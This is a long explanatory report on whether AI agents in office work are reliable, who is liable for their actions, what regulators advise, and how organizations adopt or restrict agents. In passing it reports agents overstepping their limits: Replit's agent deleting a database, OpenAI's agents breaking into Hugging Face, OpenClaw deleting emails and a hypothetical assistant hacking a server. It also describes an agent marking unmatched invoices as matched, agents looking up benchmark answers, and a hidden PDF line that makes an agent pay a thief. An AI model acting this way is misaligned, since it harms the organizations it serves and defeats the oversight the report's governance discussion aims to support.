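The curve also allows a rough estimate of how much the horizon shrinks when a higher success rate is required. It has the form P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon, and the two published values imply a β of about 0.58. The horizon would then be about seven minutes at 90% success and about seven seconds at 99%. METR doesn't publish these two figures, and the 99% one in particular shouldn't be taken literally, because it lies far outside the range where the curve has much support. Still, the estimates help explain why a long 50% horizon offers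 little reassurance for work such as accounting, where errors must be rare.

When METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph requiring only 50% success "does not address reliable performance" and that there were no data for 95% or 99%. But a 50% horizon doesn't have to mean that the agent has an even chance of solving each task. An agent that always solves half of the five-hour tasks and never solves the others would get the same horizon as one that solves each of them half the time. METR's gap shows how fast success declines as tasks get longer, but it doesn't separate hard tasks from unlucky runs, as outcome consistency is meant to do.

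The time horizon estimates are uncertain. In January 2026, METR re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks, and the values changed somewhat (METR, 2026), so the Opus 4.5 figures aren't strictly comparable with later ones. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

### Will more capable models be reliable anyway?

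Some people expect unpredictability to disappear as models improve, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report full confidence every time. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* lends some support to this view. It attributes models' ability to complete longer tasks mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use.

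The Princeton data also partly support it. The four agents with the highest average success on the dashboard, all above 74%, also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency. Some of this is arithmetic, because an agent with average success a can't have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)². This minimum is only 0.36 at 80% success, but it rises to 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%, so if agents get close to perfect, they will have to become consistent.

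Rabanser and colleagues accept the argument for a perfect agent but think it doesn't apply in practice, since current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder ones. They also point out that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. On their dashboard, three agents succeed between 79% and 80% of the time. Two score 0.65 and 0.66 for discrimination. The third, which is the most accurate of all 15, scores 0.54, so its confidence is almost no help in deciding which answers to trust.

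The dispute is over how soon agents will approach perfection on a particular organization's work. Benchmarks probably make this look closer than it is. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its internal research, and finds that the 80% horizon in OpenAI's data grew far more slowly than forecast from June to October. But research at an AI laboratory is harder than matching invoices. As agents become more capable, they may well become reliable enough for a narrow, repetitive task soon, though the company would still have to measure their reliability to find out.

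### People are inconsistent too

The published tests can't settle whether agents are more consistent than people. A clerk may treat the same invoice differently on Monday morning and Friday afternoon, so it is fair to object to demands for perfection from software. People typically answer over 90% of GAIA's questions correctly, but the Princeton study didn't test how consistently they answer when asked the same question five times.

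Human mistakes are also easier to manage in some respects. The signs of reliability listed in AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, the Princeton group's account for a general audience, include admitting uncertainty instead of guessing confidently and making mistakes that are usually fixable. A clerk who has never seen a delivery charge before will probably ask a colleague. Ten clerks at a company are also unlikely to develop the same bad habit overnight, but ten copies of an agent may do so after one update to the model.

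### Different routes and steady mistakes

If the payment draft is correct, it often doesn't matter whether the agent searched its notes or looked up the order first. Rabanser and colleagues say users can leave the measures of action order out of the score. They consider variety an advantage for brainstorming.

The steps an agent takes in company systems can matter even if the result is right. Suppose the chairs agent reads the rival furniture makers' quotes on one run in ten before it emails the supplier. The email may be identical each time, but on that one run the agent could have leaked confidential prices. A tester who watched five runs would have a 59% chance of never seeing the agent read the quotes. Auditors also have more to check if an agent arrives at each correct payment through different steps.

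An agent can be consistent and still be wrong. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent answers 12.9% of the questions correctly and the most accurate 79.2%, yet both score 0.84 for outcome consistency, because the least accurate agent is consistently wrong. If an agent consistently books delivery charges to the wrong account, the error will affect every invoice with such charges until someone notices.

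Still, a consistent mistake is usually easier to deal with than a random one, because engineers can reproduce it and write a check for it. The exception is a weakness that an attacker can exploit repeatedly, and the Princeton tests don't cover attacks.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow basis for judgements about office work. They ran each benchmark with only one harness, and another might give different results. They set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they are with ordinary settings. GPT-4o, an old model that makes mistakes of its own, judged whether the agents had broken any rules. None of the tests follows an agent over weeks of work as its memory grows.

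The fault test seems milder than it sounds. The researchers trigger a fault in 20% of tool calls, but their published outline of the program shows the software making up to three retries, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. If it works as outlined, only about 2% of calls end in an error that the agent has to handle. This may be one reason nearly every model did well.

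Faulty benchmarks can also distort the results. GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting succeeded on 51.6% of the airline tasks in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* and 67.7% in its *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which leaves out the tasks with errors. On GAIA, the Princeton group found that agents could look up the correct answers in a file in their workspace or on websites that host copies of the test. The group has since closed these loopholes, but other groups' GAIA scores may include answers that agents looked up.

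METR's tasks have different gaps, according to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*: software scores all of them, none involves other agents, and very few penalize a single mistake. In a payment, by contrast, one wrong account number can lose the whole amount.

The Princeton group argues that its measures could have warned of failures such as the deletion of Replit's customer database. For example, testers could have reworded the instruction not to delete anything and checked whether the agent still obeyed it. The argument is plausible, but the researchers matched their measures to incidents after they had happened and report no such test of Replit's agent.

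A company can get a more relevant answer by testing the agent on its own past invoices and having the agent draft payments instead of making them. To be 95% confident that the agent fails on fewer than 1% of such invoices, the company has to see it handle about 300 different ones without a mistake, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 5%. If the agent makes one mistake, the company needs about 470 invoices in total. To check whether the agent is consistent, the company has to run at least some of the invoices several times. After the vendor's next update, it has to repeat at least enough of the test to notice a change.

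## Who answers for an agent's actions, and what do authorities ask?

Suppose the chairs agent handles 300 test invoices without a mistake. In its second month of real work, it clicks a reorder button on the supplier's website and buys another 40 chairs. The supplier ships them and bills the company €6,000. Nobody can sue the agent, because it isn't a legal person and owns nothing. The order came from the company's account, so the supplier will expect the company to pay.

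### The airline that blamed its chatbot

In one case, Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for the chatbot on its website. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but got no refund.

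In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its representatives said, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

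Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, which occurs when a company carelessly gives misleading information to someone it owes a duty of care, and that person reasonably relies on it and loses money. He didn't hold that a company is liable for every mistake its software makes. Small claims decisions also don't bind other courts. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* adds that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI at all. This probably matters little, since Rivers saw no difference between a chatbot and an ordinary web page.

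### What a missing record costs

Air Canada lost two further points because it didn't produce evidence. Its defence based on its contract terms failed because it didn't supply them. It also didn't show what the bereavement fare would have been. Rivers drew an adverse inference, assuming that the missing evidence wouldn't have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 per flight.

A company that can't explain its agent could end up in a similar position, although neither point concerned the chatbot's records. To defend itself against a negligence claim, it has to show that it took reasonable care, for instance by testing the agent and restricting its permissions. If nobody can tell why the agent ordered the chairs, the company will also struggle to prove that the vendor's latest update caused the order, or to assure the supplier that the agent won't do it again. The company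 may have to switch the agent off until someone finds the cause.

Unpredictability is also a weak excuse. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* explains that negligence law requires only the general kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. A company that knows its agent sometimes clicks the wrong button can foresee a wrong order, even if it doesn't know when one will happen.

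Negligence is harder to apply when several companies are involved. A May 2026 discussion paper by a working group convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority describes a hypothetical assistant that has to sign its user up for a class at midnight. The server with her data is down, so the assistant hacks it and leaks other people's information. The model's developer may never have heard of the company whose server was hacked, which makes it harder to argue that the developer owed that company a duty of care.

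### When the agent acts

Lawyers in the United States disagree about how to classify an AI agent, but the company using it is usually responsible however it is classified. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* applies the law on human agents, under which a company answers for acts it has authorized. It may also answer if it led an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent had authority, or if it knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorized act. For example, if an agent orders too many chairs and the office unpacks and uses the extra ones, the company may have approved the order after the fact.

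Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. This is stricter for a company than the treatment of employees, because an employer can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside the job but can't argue that about a tool. Nearly every US state has adopted a law under which a contract made by an "electronic agent" can bind a company even if no person reviewed it.

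Responsibility can extend to the vendor too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers, on the theory that the vendor had acted as the employers' agent. Mondaq describes the law overall as unsettled.

Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon from the user's own account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorize the company's AI products. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block them. Amazon sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. A district court barred the assistant from Amazon in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court,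 lifted the ban on 4 August.

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the result depended on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The judges therefore held that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers.

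By the same reasoning, if the clerk's browser agent visits the supplier's website from the clerk's computer, the clerk is the one accessing it. The judges left open the possibility that a vendor could be liable if its servers contacted the website directly or its agent had more autonomy. The result might therefore be different for an agent that browses from the vendor's computers, as ChatGPT's agent mode does. The ruling is also preliminary and covers only the two anti-hacking laws. A website's owner can still sue for breach of its terms of service, so a company that sends agents to its suppliers' websites needs to know whether the terms allow them.

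Anti-hacking laws generally require intent or knowledge, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. Since the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, a nonprofit and Florida's attorney general have sued the company, and Florida has also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill, which had not become law by early November, could make companies that build or run agents civilly and criminally liable when the agents hack something. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, thinks existing law already puts the focus on companies rather than their models, as Keith reports in *Panel* (2026).

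### Contracts and insurance

A contract between the company and the agent's vendor doesn't bind the furniture supplier, which never signed it, so the supplier can still demand its €6,000 from the company. The contract only determines whether the company can recover the money from the vendor afterwards.

A company often can't recover the full cost of an AI agent's mistake from the vendor. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Software contracts also commonly cap what the vendor owes. If a company pays €3,000 a year for an agent, the cap is one year's fees, and the agent sends €50,000 to a thief, the company loses at least €47,000 even if the vendor was at fault.

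A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher liability cap, advance notice of model changes, and access to the vendor's traces after an incident. A small office usually has to accept the standard terms, so its best protection is to limit how much the agent can spend.

Insurance covers some of the remaining risk. In May 2025 Lloyd's of London launched policies through the start-up Armilla that cover court claims by customers or other third parties harmed by an underperforming AI product, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). Showing that a product underperformed requires knowing how well it normally performs, so a company without test results may find such cover hard to use. As described, the policies also wouldn't obviously cover the company's own losses, such as the cost of 40 chairs it doesn't need.

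Ordinary business policies may not cover them either. Verisk, whose standard wordings many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026, so a company has to check whether its insurer has added one. Participants at the panel where Rieke spoke also discussed mandatory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, modelled on the US scheme for nuclear accidents, but that would be for much larger losses than a wrong order causes.

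### Law, expectation or advice

Authorities have published many texts that apply to agents, but only some are binding. The table includes work by NIST, the US standards institute; FINRA, which oversees US brokerages; and APRA, which supervises Australian banks, insurers and pension funds.

| Text | Status | Does it bind the office with the chairs agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance by six cybersecurity agencies, May 2026 | Advice | No |
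| Singapore's framework for agentic AI, January 2026 | Advice | No |
| NIST's work on agent identity and incidents, 2026 | Advice | No, unless a contract or a government programme requires it |
| FINRA's 2026 oversight report | Supervisory expectation | Only if it is a US brokerage |
| APRA's standards on operational risk and information security | Law | Only if APRA supervises it |
| UK senior managers regime | Law | Only if it is a UK financial firm |
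| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Law, but these duties start in December 2027 | Not for matching invoices |

Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that the joint guidance is not legally binding but may influence regulators and industry standards. A customer could write parts of the guidance into a contract, and a court might consider it when deciding what counts as reasonable care.

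### The joint guidance of May 2026

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May. Its co-authors are the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks into five categories:

| Risk category | What goes wrong | How it might affect the chairs agent |
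|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs, or someone uses its identity | It can edit suppliers' bank details |
| Design and configuration | Someone makes an insecure choice when setting up the agent | Nobody reviews the rights of an add-on that converts currencies |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or an attacker manipulates it | Told to clear a backlog, it marks unmatched invoices as matched |
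| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | It trusts another agent's wrong delivery record and drafts a payment |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Three agents handled the invoice, and each log looks reasonable |

These categories overlap. In the agencies' procurement scenario, for example, excessive access lets an attacker approve payments, and the legitimate-looking logs then delay detection.

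The agencies advise organizations to adopt agents with security in mind and never give them "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering other solutions first, including dropping a low-value process. If the chair supplier can send its invoices as structured data with an order number, ordinary software can match them to orders, and the office may not need an agent for this.

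The agencies make over 100 recommendations, by Mayer Brown's count, to those who design, develop, deploy and operate agents. They want each agent to have a separate identity, and high-impact actions to require temporary credentials issued only when needed. They also say an agent shouldn't be able to change its own privileges. If it passes authority to another agent, that authority should expire, and the system should record who granted it.

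They recommend logging the agent's tool calls, memory use, decisions and any change in its privileges, with tool use in a form people can read. These logs can still omit what an outside tool did.

Designers or operators, not the agent, have to decide which actions need a person's consent. The agencies suggest classifying actions by possible impact, likelihood and whether they can be reversed. They want a person to give approval before a system is reset or critical records are deleted, although people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them.

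Staged autonomy means starting an agent with few permissions and close supervision, then giving it more freedom as evaluations justify it. The operator should also be ready to withdraw that freedom and restore an earlier version of the agent after failures. In the chairs example, the agent might spend its first month only suggesting matches, then create drafts, and later release small payments to established suppliers. The agencies don't say how many successful runs justify each step, so the organization has to set its own threshold.

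### Is "low-risk only" too strict?

The agencies write that organizations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks." One objection is that this rules out much of the work worth paying for, since almost everything an accounts department handles, even a routine invoice, is sensitive.

The agencies aren't consistent about limiting agents to low-risk tasks, however. They also set rules for high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk tasks, and their conclusion recommends beginning with such tasks. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organizations to start with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". It also called agentic AI a potential "force multiplier" for cyber defenders, and an agent that defends a network needs access to critical systems.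 The low-risk limit therefore makes more sense as a starting rule than as a permanent one.

Read that way, I think the advice is sound. The company can get much of the benefit from an agent that looks up orders and prepares drafts while a manager still releases the money. The restriction is a bigger drawback when the work can't be split this way. An agent that locks an intruder's account at three in the morning is useful only if it can act without waiting for someone's approval. The agencies' test of impact, likelihood and reversibility is more helpful here than the label "low-risk", because an administrator can unlock an account in a minute but may never recover a deleted database.

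The label is also hard to apply in advance, as Andrew Bird's gym booking showed.

### NIST's work on identity and incidents

NIST has focused on identifying agents and tracing their authority, and has said less about which tasks they should do. In January 2026 it asked for information on securing agents, and its *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* says the results will inform voluntary guidelines. In February it started a programme to support industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agent security and identity, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*.

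That month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published a list of open questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need, and how to ensure non-repudiation, meaning that someone who authorized an action can't credibly deny it later.

In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* warned that sharing a login with an agent undermines non-repudiation. If the supplier's website shows an order under the clerk's name, the company can't easily prove whether she or the agent placed it. Asking her to approve everything doesn't fully solve this, because if she clicks "allow" out of habit, the company has a record of her consent but little evidence that she understood the request.

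NIST published ten design principles for agent identity on 27 October, after receiving more than 600 responses to its February paper. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that, under these principles, each agent should have a separate identity that can be traced to whoever launched it. An agent should have only minimal, temporary and revocable access, and shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, and plans a practice guide with worked examples.

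Some of this work may become binding. IDMWORKS, a consultancy, expects NIST to publish sets of security controls for single agents and groups of agents in late 2026 or 2027, and organizations that follow US federal security rules would have to meet them.

On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA also published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, mainly for organizations that train or test agents, though deployers can use them too. Following a September executive order, the agencies now call AI "super intelligence". They define a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. An unauthorized financial transaction can qualify, but actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed.

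If a hidden line in the PDF makes the chairs agent pay a thief, the payment would therefore not primarily be a control incident, but it could be one if the agent paid on its own initiative. The company can't classify the payment without knowing what the agent read beforehand.

### Singapore and the financial supervisors

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, covers many of the same measures as the joint guidance. It asks organizations to assess and limit risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. The main difference is that it has no general rule to keep agents to low-risk tasks and lets organizations judge which uses are suitable. The framework is voluntary and doesn't settle who pays after an accident, which the May discussion paper addresses.

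In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warns brokerages to develop procedures for agents that may act beyond what their users intended, according to PYMNTS. This is a supervisory expectation, so a brokerage without such procedures may have to explain why at its next examination.

APRA's prudential standards legally bind the firms it supervises, and they apply to agents as they do to other systems. CPS 230, the standard on operational risk, makes the board ultimately accountable, even when a service provider does part of the work. CPS 234, on information security, requires a firm to notify APRA within 72 hours of becoming aware of a material security incident. A firm that can't reconstruct what its agent did may have to make that report without knowing which data the agent exposed.

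In the UK, the senior managers regime makes named individuals responsible for parts of a financial firm. If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement, the regulator can act against the manager in charge of that area if she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. If a bank's agent wrongly refused hundreds of refunds, the manager responsible would want to show who tested the agent, what limits she approved and how she responded to the first complaints.

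### Which office agents the EU AI Act reaches

The EU AI Act requires logging and human oversight for high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems to record events automatically, and both providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months may be too short for some investigations. If an auditor asks in late September about a note an agent saved in early March, the company may have lawfully deleted the record of that session.

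The provider must also build the system so that people can understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A clerk who can see an agent's decisions but has no authority to reverse them wouldn't meet this requirement.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts. The listed uses include recruitment, decisions on promotion or dismissal, and assessing a person's creditworthiness. They don't include matching invoices, sorting emails or booking travel, so the duties don't cover most ordinary office agents.

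The same agent can fall under the high-risk rules if the office gives it other work. If the office also uses the chairs agent to assign tasks to clerks based on how fast each one works, that use is on the high-risk list, even though the model, vendor and login haven't changed.

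## How do these concerns decide which agents organizations adopt?

A company that has to pay for its agent's mistakes can refuse the agent, restrict it, keep it in a trial, or give it more access as it proves reliable. It is hard to tell how many companies have chosen each option. Published figures for organizations with agents in real use range from 9% to almost 60%.

### How far adoption has gone

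Much of this spread comes from differences in how the surveys were done. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest survey by the consultancy McKinsey. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) covers a larger but more selective group. Lichtenberg (2025), in *HBR*, summarises a survey by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, and Campus Technology's *Agentic AI Moves from Pilot Phase to Production* describes one for Caylent, a company that builds AI systems on Amazon's cloud.

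| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | 1,719 people at all levels, May–June 2026 | To what extent the organization uses AI agents in each of a list of business functions | 40% of large and 22% of smaller organizations are scaling agents in at least one function | McKinsey |
| Deloitte | 3,235 senior leaders at organizations that already use AI daily, August–September 2025 | "To what extent is your organization utilizing agentic AI in its operations?" | 23% at least moderately | Deloitte |
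| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services | 603 business and technology leaders, July 2025 | Wording not given in Lichtenberg's article | 9% have fully deployed agents, and half are piloting or exploring them | Workato and Amazon Web Services |
| Caylent | 200 senior leaders, all already exploring agents in engineering or cloud operations | Wording not given in Campus Technology's article | 59.5% run agents autonomously in production | Caylent |

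The highest figure, Caylent's 59.5%, comes from the narrowest group. All of Caylent's respondents worked at organizations that were already exploring agents, so the sample excluded companies that had decided against them. The figure combines the 36% of respondents who ran agents in production "within defined guardrails" with the 23.5% who had deployed them broadly.

Adoption figures also depend on how a survey defines an agent. McKinsey told respondents to count only systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a job on their own. Deloitte's question, as printed, has no definition, so one respondent may have counted a customer service chatbot that another left out. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) reports that three-quarters of enterprise leaders say they are adopting agentic AI, but only a small minority have it in meaningful production beyond "agentish" chatbots.

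A survey's headline figure also depends on how much use counts as adoption. Deloitte's 23% includes everyone who reported moderate use. Counting only extensive use or full integration would have reduced it to 3%. McKinsey's 40% includes any large company that is scaling agents in a single department, even if nobody in its accounts department has ever used one. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, companies most often scale agents in IT, where only 12% of all respondents report doing so.

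Some of the difference is due to timing. Harvard's researchers asked their questions almost a year before McKinsey's did, and agents improved a good deal in between. But McKinsey's figure for organizations with revenue below $1 billion barely changed, from 21% in 2025 to 22% in 2026, while the figure for large ones rose from 27% to 40%.

Companies with something to sell paid for all four surveys. Workato sells automation software, Amazon sells the computing that agents run on, and McKinsey and Deloitte advise companies on AI. A sponsor usually has a say in whom to ask and which result to put in the headline, though this doesn't make the answers false. McKinsey's survey seems the best guide of the four because it includes organizations that don't use AI and defines its terms. It suggests that large companies now commonly use agents somewhere, but that agents are still uncommon in any particular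 department.

Deloitte's respondents expected the share of organizations making at least moderate use of agents to reach 74% within two years, but such forecasts deserve less weight because respondents can be poor at predicting what their own organizations will do. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, and a year later only 14% reported that it had.

### What leaders say they would allow

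Only 6% of the respondents in Lichtenberg's article fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own. Another 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised or less important work. In Caylent's survey, however, 98% would let an agent change live systems on its own under specific conditions.

These answers are compatible. A manager who doesn't fully trust an agent may still let it release payments of up to €200 to known suppliers. But respondents can agree to unspecified conditions without taking any risk, so the 98% is weak evidence of what these companies would permit. Answers were more cautious when Caylent asked about a more concrete case. When something goes wrong in a live system, 30.5% want the agent to raise an alert and a person to decide on the repair, while only 8.5% want the agent to close the incident alone, with people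 reviewing it afterwards.

The survey also gives some idea of who decides. Respondents named security teams (54.5%) and compliance and risk teams (48%) as the main internal blockers, and only 16% named engineers. Security and compliance staff have to explain accidents but gain little from faster work, so they have good reason to ask for more control than engineers do.

### Companies that refused OpenClaw

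Meta and other large technology companies banned OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, over fears of privacy breaches and unpredictable behaviour. The source for the bans is *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor.

In early 2026, the South Korean internet companies Naver and Kakao and the second-hand marketplace Danggeun told employees that they were restricting OpenClaw (Financial News, 2026). Kakao said it was restricting the agent on its internal network and work devices to protect company information. According to Bizhankook, the Korean companies acted because they judged that existing security systems couldn't control an agent with access to internal company systems. Several Chinese government offices and state-owned firms also told staff not to install OpenClaw on work devices,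 according to unnamed people cited in Kaohoon International's *China Restricts OpenClaw AI Use in Government and State Firms* (2026).

Nearly all of these organizations gave security as their reason. Only the account of Meta's ban mentions unpredictable behaviour, so the bans are better evidence of demand for control than for predictability in particular. They were also easy decisions, because employees had installed OpenClaw themselves and companies usually didn't have to cancel a contract or rebuild a process to ban it.

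Software companies saw the refusals as a business opportunity. Palazzolo reports in *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* that Nvidia and several start-ups were working on safer, "enterprise-ready" versions. Named organizations that later lifted their bans are much harder to find, perhaps because approvals get less news coverage than bans.

### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

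In December 2025 Gartner told its clients that chief information security officers "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", as TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers* reported. Its reasons included prompt injection, stolen credentials and ordinary errors, such as an agent making an expensive and incorrect purchase. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* adds the risk that employees might have the browser complete their compulsory security training for them.

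Some employees were already using the products. Briefly's *Keep AI browsers out of your enterprise, warns Gartner* cites the security company Cyberhaven, which found that 27.7% of organizations had at least one user of OpenAI's Atlas browser. Because one user is enough to count an organization, the figure shows how widely Atlas had spread but not how heavily those organizations used it.

There seems to be no public count of the firms that followed Gartner's advice. Those that tried would have found some browsers much easier to block than others. An administrator can keep Comet or Atlas off company computers without much disruption, because few people depend on them. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma Browser* points out that Chrome is far harder to block because so many organizations already use it. Thurrott's *Gartner* explains that Gartner's definition is based on features such as an AI sidebar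 that can work with the contents of a tab, so being familiar doesn't exempt a browser.

Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) argued that the blanket ban was futile because the technology had already spread throughout the enterprise. That is a good objection to a ban on named products, but an administrator who can't remove Chrome may still be able to turn off its agent.

Some firms are buying managed browsers, which let an administrator decide what employees and their agents can do on each site. Google and Palo Alto Networks sell them. Gartner expects the share of firms using them to rise from 10% to 25% by 2028, according to Google's *Complimentary 2026 Gartner® Market Guide for Secure Enterprise Browsers* (2026). The forecast doesn't show how many buyers are reacting to AI.

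### How banks limit their agents

Banks are a useful test because they have strict supervisors, risk large losses and have plenty of money to spend on AI. They mostly restrict agents instead of refusing them. Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* reports that all the major US banks use agents, in areas including payments and wealth management. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, several banks set up teams to check their own systems for similar weaknesses.

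Unnamed sources said some banks now separate agents from critical systems, limit how long an agent can keep working, and keep passwords and activity records out of its reach. These banks also prepare ways to keep operating if they have to shut an agent down. One source said the attack had discouraged adoption of the newest models, although no bank had suffered such an incident.

US banks had already been blocking other companies' agents from operating in customer accounts and making transactions. A business can therefore approve an agent that its bank won't accept. In the chairs example, the clerk's agent could prepare the €6,180 payment, but a bank with this policy would make a person enter it.

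For months Goldman Sachs let many employees use Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's coding tools, and in July 2026 its chief information officer praised the programs that traders and bankers had made with them. In October the bank limited the tools to engineers and "strats", who combine trading, mathematics and programming, according to NDTV's *Goldman Sachs Restricts AI Coding Tools For Traders, Bankers*.

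A spokesman said Goldman had weighed "productivity and risk management" while experimenting with the tools, then given them to the people best suited to use them. He didn't say which factor counted more. The decision fits a concern about control, because an engineer is more likely than a trader to notice a bad command. It would also make sense if Goldman had found that the traders' programs weren't worth their cost. Some traders were frustrated because they had used the tools to monitor client trades and model market changes.

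### Pilots and wider access in stages

Many organizations avoid the choice by keeping the agent in a pilot. In Deloitte's survey, only 25% of respondents had moved at least 40% of their AI experiments into production, though 54% expected to reach that level within three to six months. A pilot is cheap because a small team can run it on cleaned-up data, away from the company's main systems, but those conditions also leave out much of what can go wrong. Deloitte describes projects planned for three months that stretched to 18 once integration problems appeared.

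Forrester recommends starting with limited, reversible tasks behind approval gates and widening the agent's autonomy only when the controls have worked well enough to justify it. This is close to the staged autonomy in the joint government guidance. Forrester cites Bank of New York as an advanced regulated firm and considers its employees ready to manage highly autonomous agents, but the bank hasn't captured the full value expected from agents.

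It isn't clear how many companies adopt agents in stages. Campus Technology concludes from Caylent's survey that enterprises start with work whose effects they can control. The most common use was automated testing and scanning, at 67.5%, which fits that conclusion. But the second was incident response and repair, at 60.5%, which can easily damage a live system. These figures also combine companies that have deployed an agent with companies that are only evaluating one.

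### Salesforce's fixed steps

Vendors have responded by selling more predictable agents. Salesforce, which makes sales and customer service software, sells an agent platform called Agentforce. In its older design, the language model chose every action as the agent ran. Salesforce now writes that this left "no guaranteed path through the workflow", because a model can act differently on identical inputs. It considers this variation acceptable in many conversations but not in loan approvals or patient triage.

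In October 2025 Salesforce introduced Agent Script, a programming language that lets a customer fix some of an agent's steps in advance. The model still interprets what a person wants and writes the replies, while ordinary code determines which steps follow and in what order. Salesforce also offers Agent Graph, a structural map meant to keep an agent on track. The staffing company Adecco, for example, has agents that question job candidates in natural language but must follow an exact procedure to qualify them.

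For the chairs invoice, a fixed procedure might look like this:

1. The model reads the PDF and returns the order number and the amount.
2. Code looks up the order and compares the two amounts.
3. If the difference is no more than €200, code creates a payment draft for the account on file.
4. Otherwise, code sends the invoice to the clerk, and the model writes a short explanation.

The agent can't skip the comparison or open the rival furniture makers' quotes, because the model doesn't make either choice. An auditor can read the steps before anyone runs them. The model may still misread €9,180 as €6,180, and the code would then compare the wrong number.

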